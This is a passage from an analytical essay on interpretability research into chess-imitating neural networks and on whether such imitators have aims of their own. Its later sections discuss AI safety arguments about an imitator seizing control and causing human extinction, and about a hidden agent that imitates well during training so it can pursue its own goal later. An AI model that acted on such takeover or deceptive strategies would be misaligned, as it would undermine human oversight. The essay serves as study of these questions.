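At a low rating setting, Maia-2 might stop detecting threats on the board, or it might detect them and still predict a move that ignores them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to determine which happens. They ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, giving both players the same rating. They kept 1.15 million positions in which it blundered at the lowest setting but predicted the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that.

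They also defined 172 "concepts", which are yes-or-no facts about a chess position. Of these, 128 are about whether the piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks, pins, exposed kings and open files. In 93.6% of the positions, the move at high skill settings dealt with at least one concept that the move at low settings did not.

Linear probes read the facts from Maia-2's internal states with an average accuracy of about 96%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy typically varied by about half a percentage point across skill settings. Probes trained at the highest setting were still about 93% accurate at the lowest. So the skill setting changes the internal states a little, but probes can still detect a threat to the queen when Maia-2 imitates a beginner.

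Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising, because the layers that receive the ratings add to the earlier analysis of the board instead of replacing it. A low rating could stop the probes from detecting a threat only if the later layers removed information the network had already computed.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network could use it to choose a better move. Jiao and colleagues ran two tests of whether it could. In the first, they retrained only the output layer, which turns the final internal state into a score for each move and contains 8.2% of the parameters. They trained a separate output layer for each of the 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, and trained each one to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its highest skill setting.

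Second, Jiao and colleagues strengthened parts of the network's internal state without changing its parameters. They identified these parts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an internal state down into features, only a few of which are active at once. They amplified the features most closely associated with a concept and, as a control, randomly chosen features. The table shows how often the network chose the best move.

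| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | New output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The new output layer uses the same internal states as the old one, so those states must contain enough information to pick out most of the best moves. Training the new layer only on states from the highest setting still produced 80.0% in the lowest band. The network therefore represents the information relevant to choosing a move in much the same way at both ends of the scale.

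These gains are weak evidence of Maia-2's strength in ordinary games. The 14.4% figure is low because Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the lowest setting blunders. They also chose only positions that the highest setting solves, and trained the output layer to repeat that setting's answers. The experiment shows that low settings can recover the play of high settings, but it can't show any ability beyond what the high settings already have.

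The selection may also have made the task much easier. For a concept such as "the opponent's piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders", Jiao and colleagues kept only positions where the best move deals with that fact, presumably by capturing on e5. An output layer trained on these positions could score well by favouring captures on e5. Each new layer did worse on average than the original layer on positions for other concepts, at every skill setting from 1200 upwards. They take this as a sign that each layer draws on knowledge of one concept, but a layer that merely favoured captures on e5 would also do worse on those positions.

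Testing the layers on positions where the capture is a mistake would help settle this. Steering has a similar weakness, since someone has to choose which concept to amplify in each position. But amplifying the right features helped far more than amplifying random ones, so those features influence the choice of move.

The evidence that networks keep the information at low skill settings is stronger than the evidence about how well they could use it there. Keeping it also helps a network imitate weak players. Some 1100-rated players take an undefended queen and others miss it, and a network can't predict how often they take it without detecting that the queen is undefended. The rating then affects how much that fact raises the predicted probability of the capture.

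The change must begin before the original output layer, which is the same at every setting and receives no rating, but Jiao and colleagues don't claim to have found where in the network it happens. Their concepts describe only the current board, so the study doesn't show whether Maia-2 calculates further ahead at high settings.

### Later layers matter more at higher ratings

Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are small units that pass information between squares. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off each head of the 23-million-parameter version in turn, at every rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100. He recorded how much this changed the network's score for a particular move, and then calculated the average depth of the influence:

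$$D = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\, m_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} m_\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, numbered from 0 to 7, and $m_\ell$ is the total size of the changes caused by switching off the heads in that layer.

He focused on forks that attack the king and queen at once, which normally win the queen. For comparison, he measured the network's top-ranked alternative to the fork in the same positions, and its top-ranked blunder that leaves a piece undefended. The table shows how much the average depth increases, in layers, between ratings of 700 and 2500.

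| Move measured | Pawn forks | Bishop forks | Knight forks | Rook forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fork | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| Best other move | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Blunder | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The average depth for forks rose at every step up the rating scale, but roughly 40% to 60% of the increase came between 700 and 1000. The average depth for blunders also rose, even though they became less probable at higher ratings, so the effect doesn't just reflect greater confidence in a good move. Raising the rating seems to have a general effect of about a quarter of a layer, and forks shift further.

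The average depth can increase without any computation moving to a later layer. Suppose a head in layer 2 changes a move's score by 0.6 at every rating, while one in layer 5 changes it by 0.2 at a low rating and 0.8 at a high one. The average depth rises from 2.75 to 3.71, although both heads stay in the same layers. Litman found something like this. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same at all ratings, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 became four to eight times as influential on knight forks. At 2500, those two accounted for 30% of the total effect.

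This is consistent with the stable probe results in Maia-2. Probes measure what information is present in a network, while switching off heads measures what affects a move's score. A network could represent at every rating that a knight can attack the king and queen, but its later heads could use that fact to raise the move's score only at high ratings. However, the two studies used different networks. Maia-3 receives the rating at the start, so a low setting could prevent it from computing some facts. Running Jiao and colleagues' probes on Maia-3 would show whether this happens.

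In a second measurement, which reads the network's preferences from its intermediate layers, a fork's score also reached 75% of its final value in a later layer at higher ratings. Litman had predicted in *Fork Around and Find Out Part 1* that tactical ideas would instead appear in earlier layers as the rating rose.

The function of the later heads is less clear. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* reports that another Maia-3 head, which at first looked like a fork detector, mainly suppresses pointless knight moves, though it does affect forks.

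Greater depth in the network also does not appear to mean longer calculation. Litman compares the shift with evidence that human players plan further ahead as they improve, but in his puzzle tests the extra shift for the winning move did not grow with the length of the checkmate. It was 0.15 layers for checkmates in one move, 0.10 for checkmates in two and 0.12 for checkmates in three. If the later heads were working through longer sequences, the extra shift should have been larger for the longer checkmates.

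### Look-ahead in Leela

The best evidence that a chess network can calculate ahead internally comes from Leela, whose network can also play without its usual external search. Unlike the Maias, it learned from self-play rather than human games, and its training data recorded how often a search examined each move. Its demonstrator therefore looked ahead before every move.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves without search but a weaker version doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White's rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network chooses the knight move because of the checkmate, information about h4 should affect its choice before the knight has moved.

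To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran Leela on both versions and copied its internal state for a single square from the altered position into the original. When they did this in a middle layer for the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example), the probability of the correct first move fell, on average by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, even the most sensitive other square had a much smaller effect.

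One attention head also passes information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Setting the single attention value that links these two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million values, sharply reduced the probability the network gave the correct move in over 10% of puzzles. A probe predicted the player's second move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a random network.

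The puzzles were unusually hard and Leela solved all of them, so the study doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also tested only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer puzzles and found signs of the player's third move and weak signs of the fourth. In puzzles with two promising lines, disrupting the squares that mattered to one often made the network choose the other. These effects varied greatly in strength with the type of position.

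Leela may compute the correct move but play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the network's top-ranked move after each layer. In thousands of puzzles, this move was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong at the final one. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, but its last layers shifted towards safer moves, and 87% of the puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

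Leela and Maia-2 can therefore both contain the information needed to find the best move and still choose a different one. This is an error for Leela, because the search it learned from would have put about 93% of its weight on the correct move in these puzzles. When Maia-2 is set to a low skill level, the worse move may correctly predict what a weak player would do.

Sandmann and colleagues also compared temperatures in their tournament. Leela's network was rated 2268 with greedy play and 1367 at a temperature of 1. The two ratings may not be on exactly the same scale, but the gap is very large for a network that never learned from a crowd of human players. Low temperatures can evidently help whenever the training data spread probability over inferior moves, as search records also do.

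### The missing test on a human imitator

Nobody appears to have repeated these look-ahead tests on a chess network trained to imitate people. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a slightly closer test, on an image model that learned to draw the first move of a puzzle's solution. Probes on the model's internal states predicted the opponent's reply and the player's next move better than any baseline. One baseline received the board and the correct first move, so the probes weren't just computing the continuation from that information. But the model learned from puzzle solutions, which are the best moves, and human players often choose other moves.

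Language models do learn from human behaviour, but the evidence from them is weaker. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarizes earlier attempts to read upcoming words from a model's internal states. These attempts found little sign of upcoming words in small models and modest signs in larger ones.

Maia-3 would suit Jenner and colleagues' test because, like Leela, it represents each square separately. Researchers could give it the same puzzles at ratings of 1100 and 2500 and see whether the square of the player's second move matters more at the higher rating. If it does, raising the rating makes the network look further ahead as well as give more weight to threats already on the board. Allie's trouble against strong players suggests that any look-ahead in an imitator is limited.

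A positive result would still not show that Maia-3 aims to win. Strong human players look ahead, so a network may have to compute what they foresaw to predict their moves. At a lower requested rating, the same network predicts the mistakes of weaker players. The experiments on Maia-2 found that its knowledge of the board stays much the same at every skill setting, but none of these studies tested whether a network also has a goal that stays the same.

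## Averaged demonstrators or an agent of the network's own

It's hard to test whether a chess imitator has a goal of its own without first deciding what would count as one. Four kinds of behaviour would be relevant. The network might find good moves in positions that no demonstrator could solve. It might plan, choosing a move because of what will follow. It might pursue the same aim whatever rating the user requests. Or it might choose differently if its choices had different consequences.

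### Choices that depend on their consequences

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change how it acts if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

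In one of their examples, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$. Suppose an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has enough trials to notice. Heading left now succeeds 70% of the time. If the mouse switches sides, it is an agent under the definition.

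A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still turn the cooler on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished program generally doesn't, because its parameters no longer change.

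ChessFormer's parameters are also fixed once training ends. If the rules changed to make being checkmated a win, it would keep playing ordinary chess. The definition requires that the rule linking positions to moves would change in such a case. Choosing different moves in different positions is not enough, because a lookup table does that too.

With imitation learning, even the training process doesn't respond to which moves win. If an experimenter reversed the result of every game in ChessFormer's training data, the network would still learn to predict almost the same moves, because the result comes after all the moves in each game's text. Training does adapt to whatever reduces prediction error, so one could call it an agent whose objective is accurate prediction.

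If the rules of chess changed, people would play differently, and so would a network trained on their new games. But Kenton and colleagues look for direct links by holding everything else fixed, including how other decision-makers act. With the players' habits fixed, changing what counts as a win has no effect on the network, so the agents that respond to winning are the human players.

Under a looser definition, greedy ChessFormer is an agent to some extent. On the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", a system is an agent if it is useful to think of its behaviour as pursuing an objective, and assuming that greedy ChessFormer is trying to win helps to predict its moves. Lowering the temperature makes the same network more of an agent in this sense, because its moves then match Stockfish's more often.

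### Formulas that beat the experts they copy

Zhang and colleagues don't argue that their network is an agent. They write that denoising offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and that they have found no new abstract reasoning at low temperatures. Their theory also assumes that the test resembles the training data, which they say it would have to stop assuming to cover reasoning that combines known pieces in new ways.

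Psychologists found a similar effect decades earlier with far simpler imitators. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) fitted mathematical models to clinicians' diagnoses, which drew on several pieces of information. On this task, the models were generally more accurate than the clinicians they copied, even when Goldberg built the models from a small set of cases and tested both on new ones.

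Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled later studies of such models and again found that the models beat human judgment. The advantage was larger when researchers checked decisions against an objective outcome than when they used a subjective standard or a test score.

The explanation given in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* is that a formula removes the judge's inconsistency. In its simplest form, the calculation is

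$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between the judgments and the true outcomes. $R_e$ measures how well a weighted sum of the available information can predict the outcome, $G$ how closely the judge's weights match the best ones, and $R_s$ how consistently the judge applies those weights. A formula copied from the judge has the same $G$ and $R_e$, but it is perfectly consistent, so its $R_s$ is 1. If $G$ is 0.9, $R_e$ is 0.7 and $R_s$ is 0.8, the judge reaches a correlation of 0.50 and the formula 0.63.

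The full equation adds a term for knowledge that a weighted sum can't express, such as an unusual combination of symptoms that the judge recognises:

$$r = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

$C$ measures how much of this knowledge the judge has. With the numbers above, the judge beats the formula once $C$ exceeds about 0.29. So a formula beats a judge when discarding the judge's noise helps more than discarding the judge's knowledge hurts. The same trade-off seems to apply to greedy chess imitators, which would explain why they gain more from copying weak players than strong ones.

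A weighted sum can outperform a demonstrator without having plans or aims, so outperforming one isn't by itself evidence of agency. The network might still have agency, since its millions of parameters could contain much more than a weighted sum does.

Copying an expert also differs from fitting a formula to outcomes. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen another way, such as by simulating a clinician's judgments. A formula copied from a clinician contains information about outcomes only through that clinician's judgments. ChessFormer likewise learns about good play only through its demonstrators, whereas Leela's training also used the results of its games.

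Averaging alone doesn't explain every case where an imitator beats its demonstrators. If averaging produces the gain, the gain should shrink as the demonstrators make fewer scattered mistakes, which fits ChessFormer 1500's failure to beat its cap. But imitators can also improve on their demonstrators through selection and generalization, and Abreu and colleagues' language model answered some questions that none of its demonstrators could, without needing an aim of its own.

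### One network that plays many players

Another view is that the trained network resembles a set of rules for how games unfold. The network and its input together produce a player. An input rating of 1100 produces one player and a rating of 2500 produces another, but the network itself is neither. On this view, the network has no goals of its own, just as the rules of chess don't take a side.

If this is right, a network should play as badly as its input implies, even when it could play better. Karvonen's results fit this, because his network played badly after random opening moves until he added the skill vector. An agent trying to win would not have needed the vector to play well.

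Allie's games against people also fit this account. When Allie sampled its moves at a requested rating of about 1100, it played at roughly that level. A network that aimed to win regardless of the request should have done much better, because Allie plays better at higher settings. Its shortfall at 2500 is weaker evidence, since it may have lacked the ability to play at that level.

The networks seem to represent who is winning. Zhang and colleagues plotted ChessFormer's internal states for many positions in two dimensions, with similar states close together. Positions where one side had already won lay apart from opening positions. An agent would need this information, but a predictor would too, because people play differently when they are losing and because each training game's text ends with a result that the network must also predict.

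One difficulty for this view is that almost any behaviour could come from some imitated player. The requested rating also doesn't fully determine the player, because a greedy network that never makes an unusual move doesn't resemble any one person in its training data. The sampling rule has created a new style of play, but that rule is outside the network.

### Is predicting a player harder than being one?

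One argument for expecting more from imitators is that predicting a player is harder than playing like one. A program can play like a particular person by making moves that the person might make, but to predict their next move with certainty, it would have to know which mistake they are about to make. If some players in the archive secretly use a chess engine, predicting their moves perfectly would require finding the engine's moves, which the players couldn't find themselves.

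Human players can also spend ten minutes on a move, while a network without search has to predict it in one forward pass. Better chess knowledge can therefore keep lowering the training loss after the network has become stronger than the people it predicts, so imitation does not have to stop at the demonstrators' level.

It doesn't show what a network of limited size will learn. Suppose two moves are equally good and a player chooses between them on a whim. Predicting the choice perfectly would require something like mind-reading, but a network can keep its loss low by giving each move a probability of one half. Training improves whatever reduces the loss most easily, which may not be calculation. No amount of chess knowledge in the network could remove the inconsistency that Monroe and colleagues describe in weak players.

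How the network reaches a good answer also matters. It might first work out the best move and then estimate how a human would depart from it, or it might reproduce the steps of human thinking and succeed for the same reasons people do. Chess archives record moves without the thoughts behind them, so chess networks can copy little of that thinking. Text does contain written reasoning, and when Abreu and colleagues trained their model to write out the intermediate step, it answered far more of the questions that no demonstrator could.

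Better prediction wouldn't give the network an aim either. A network that predicted every human error would reproduce those errors at a temperature of 1. Its extra knowledge would improve its play only if something else, such as a lower temperature or a higher requested rating, changed how it chose moves.

### Could a planner inside an imitator take over?

The same dispute arises in AI safety. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) ask whether a very capable imitator of humans might seize control of the world and cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and argue that very few who gained it would accept extinction. A program that seized control and caused extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an imitator to become indistinguishable from a human.

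They then answer six arguments to the contrary. Most of these arguments involve some part of the imitator taking over the whole. One, which they trace to the AI researcher David Krueger, applies directly to chess. "Do this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do this as a human would", so a network might learn the simpler rule by mistake. A chess imitator might then play to win because winning is simpler to describe than the habits of a 1000-rated player.

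Cohen and Hutter reply that an explanation has to fit all the data, including human mistakes. A simple calculation for chess supports them. Suppose weak players choose the best of 30 legal moves 23% of the time, roughly as often as ChessFormer 1000 does when it samples. If a network gave the best move a probability of 0.98 and divided the rest equally among the others, its average loss would be about 5.6. Equal probabilities for all 30 moves would give a loss of only 3.4. So training would quickly move the network away from predicting that these players always play the best move.

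Stronger demonstrators make the two rules harder to tell apart. If every demonstrator finds the only good move in a certain kind of position, both rules fit the data there equally well. Cohen and Hutter answer that it would be cumbersome for a network to imitate humans in most situations and switch to perfect play in a few. This doesn't rule out a network that first works out the best move everywhere and then models how people depart from it. Such a network would fit the data well, but training would still not reward it for playing the best move in place of the one a weak player would choose.

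Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a program that can simulate a human reasoning from goals to actions must be able to reason that way itself, and that the part of the program that does so might pursue goals of its own. Cohen and Hutter reply that a program can work out a plan without carrying it out. A planning routine inside an imitator might return a list of actions, but the rest of the program would use the list to predict what a person does next.

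Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of puzzles in which the correct move appeared at one of Leela's intermediate layers but the network's final choice was different. This is a small example of a calculation that doesn't control the output. Internal planning would therefore meet one of the four criteria without showing that the planning determines what the network does.

Yudkowsky had also argued that accurate prediction requires choosing what to think about, and that a routine making those choices would have a goal. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, so the routine might try to gain control over people. Cohen and Hutter think it would more likely learn to act only within the computation. Its earlier choices would have had no visible effect outside the computation before the prediction was finished, and a model of its own effects that left out the outside world would be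 simpler. In a chess network, such a routine might direct attention towards a likely line of play without having any goal about who wins the game.

The last of the six arguments, adapted from work by Hubinger and colleagues, is that the network might contain a hidden agent that imitates well during training so it can pursue its own goal later. Such an agent would meet the criterion of a constant aim in its strongest form. Cohen and Hutter answer that only the part of the network that does the imitating would improve the predictions, so training would tend to weaken or replace the hidden agent. They admit that their answer depends on the network's design and isn't a proof.

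Their opening argument also has a gap, because no human has ever had the power it describes and there is no record of what a human would do with it. An imitator that acquired such power would be outside its training data, like a chess network asked to play at a rating of 3500. This leaves open whether imitation could ever give a program that much power.

### What greedy play does to the safety argument

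Cohen and Hutter assume that the imitator is hard to tell from a human. Greedy play violates this assumption because ChessFormer 1000's results alone distinguish it from all its demonstrators.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) proves a related theorem about an imitator that sometimes asks the demonstrator what to do, but needs to ask less and less often. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem puts an upper limit on its probability with the imitator in charge. The theorem doesn't cover a program that replaces the imitator's probabilities with greedy choices.

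For a single decision, the effect of greedy play is limited. Let $m$ be the probability of the most likely action, $P(E)$ the probability of some event under faithful imitation, and $Q(E)$ its probability under greedy play. If the event depends on one choice, then $Q(E) \le P(E)/m$. With $m = 0.4$, greedy play can make an event at most 2.5 times as likely. Over $T$ choices, each with a favourite of probability at least $m$, the limit becomes

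$$Q(E) \le \frac{P(E)}{m^T}$$

After 40 moves with $m = 0.4$, the factor is about 8 quadrillion, so the limit no longer guarantees anything useful.

Suppose a 1000-rated player has a 5% chance of beating a 1500-rated opponent. The chance of winning ten games in a row is then about one in ten trillion. If we ignore draws, a greedy network that plays at 1500 would do it about once in a thousand attempts. The network can therefore achieve a result that was practically impossible for its demonstrators, using only moves that they often chose.

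Greedy play can also make an imitator safer, because it would leave out a single dangerous act that few people would ever commit but that faithful sampling would occasionally produce. Greedy play carries more risk when ordinary actions become dangerous in a long and unusually consistent sequence. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion could still be right for greedy imitators, since playing at 1500 is far from superhuman, but it would need a different argument.

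Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, give a similar warning about reinforcement learning. A common precaution is to train a program for reward while keeping its choices close, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, to those of a model that only predicts trusted behaviour. They show that this precaution becomes unreliable for an advanced program when the trusted model is a Bayesian predictor, which weighs many explanations of the data by how plausible they are.

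Greedy play also stays fairly close to the original network by this measure. Its divergence is $-\ln m$ per move, or 0.92 when $m = 0.4$, yet greedy play was enough to lift ChessFormer 1000 far above its demonstrators. It has no reward to exploit, so the result on reinforcement learning doesn't apply to it directly. Cohen and colleagues propose the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do" as an alternative to "Don't do anything I wouldn't do".

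### A crowd against Carlsen

Human crowds can vote on chess moves too. From April 4 to May 20, 2025, people on Chess.com played one game as a team against Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, and drew. The pieces started in shuffled positions, so the voters couldn't rely on memorized openings. The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves* (2025) says that Carlsen got a small advantage but couldn't use it. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that the voters cast 508,000 votes, about 16,000 per move.

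On the fifth move, 35% voted for a bishop move that would have lost a piece, only 700 votes fewer than the move that won the vote. The blunder had been ahead at first. Dane Mattson, one of the team's five coaches, writes in Fischwitsch's *Magnus Vs. The World Update* that a large discussion changed the result just in time. A greedy network has no such discussion, so it is more like the early vote and would have played whichever move was ahead at that point.

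Voters didn't always follow the discussion. On move 12, they ignored the coaches' warnings and pushed a pawn. Mattson called this a positional mistake. Carlsen was pleased at first but later realized the move was good. The team then began to predict Carlsen's replies and agree on answers before voting opened, which helps keep move-by-move votes from mixing different plans.

A single draw is weak evidence of the team's strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below Carlsen would score about 9% against him, which amounts to drawing about 18% of games if the player never wins. The coaches included a grandmaster, so the draw also doesn't show that the team was better than its best member.

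Even if it was, we would not need to treat the team as a new player with an aim apart from its members'. The team would pass the test in *Discovering Agents*, because voters who learned of a rule change would vote differently, and it also planned ahead. But both abilities came from the members and their discussions.

Kenton and colleagues allow for more than one correct answer to such questions. They describe a learning program with two parts, a critic that estimates the reward for each action and an actor that chooses actions using those estimates. A detailed diagram of the program shows two agents with different objectives. A coarser diagram, also accurate, shows a single agent that tries to obtain the reward. The team that played Carlsen can likewise be described coarsely as one player or in detail as thousands.

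This reasoning doesn't apply to a network trained to imitate a crowd. ChessFormer has only an estimate of how people voted. If the rules changed, the people could change their votes, but ChessFormer's estimate would be out of date.

### What each view predicts

The table compares the predictions. "Many players" stands for the view that the network produces whichever player its input describes.

| Test | Averaged demonstrators | Many players | An agent that aims to win | Evidence |
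|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves what no demonstrator could | No | Sometimes, by combining knowledge | Yes, if able | Found with invented facts, untested in chess |
| Looks ahead | Not required | When imitating players who do | Probably, at every setting | Found in Leela, untested in human imitators |
| Has the same aim at every skill setting | No | No | Yes | Allie's and Karvonen's results suggest not |
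| Adapts when the consequences change | No | Only if the input reveals the change | Yes, once it detects the change | No direct test |

To test for new solutions in chess, researchers could collect positions that many players have reached without anyone finding the best move. If a greedy imitator found it, simple averaging would struggle to explain the result. But each position would need a large number of players, because when none of 100 players finds a move, up to about 3% of similar players might still find it. With 10,000 players, the limit falls to about 0.03%. Even then, the imitator might have combined ideas that different players used elsewhere.

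Evidence of look-ahead doesn't distinguish the last two views so easily, since an imitator of strong players may need look-ahead too. Varying the skill setting would help, because an agent that aimed to win should use its look-ahead even when asked to play at 1100, while an imitator should often ignore it. Maia-2's move predictions do get worse at low settings, although probes can still detect the threats on the board.

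Adaptation may be hardest to interpret in a language model. A researcher could describe a new rule in the prompt, such as that stalemate counts as a win, and see whether the model's moves change without further training. But people adapt when they hear about new rules, so a good imitator of people should too. To find an aim of the network's own, the researcher would also have to vary the imitated player's goal and look for a preference that remained even when that player was trying to lose.
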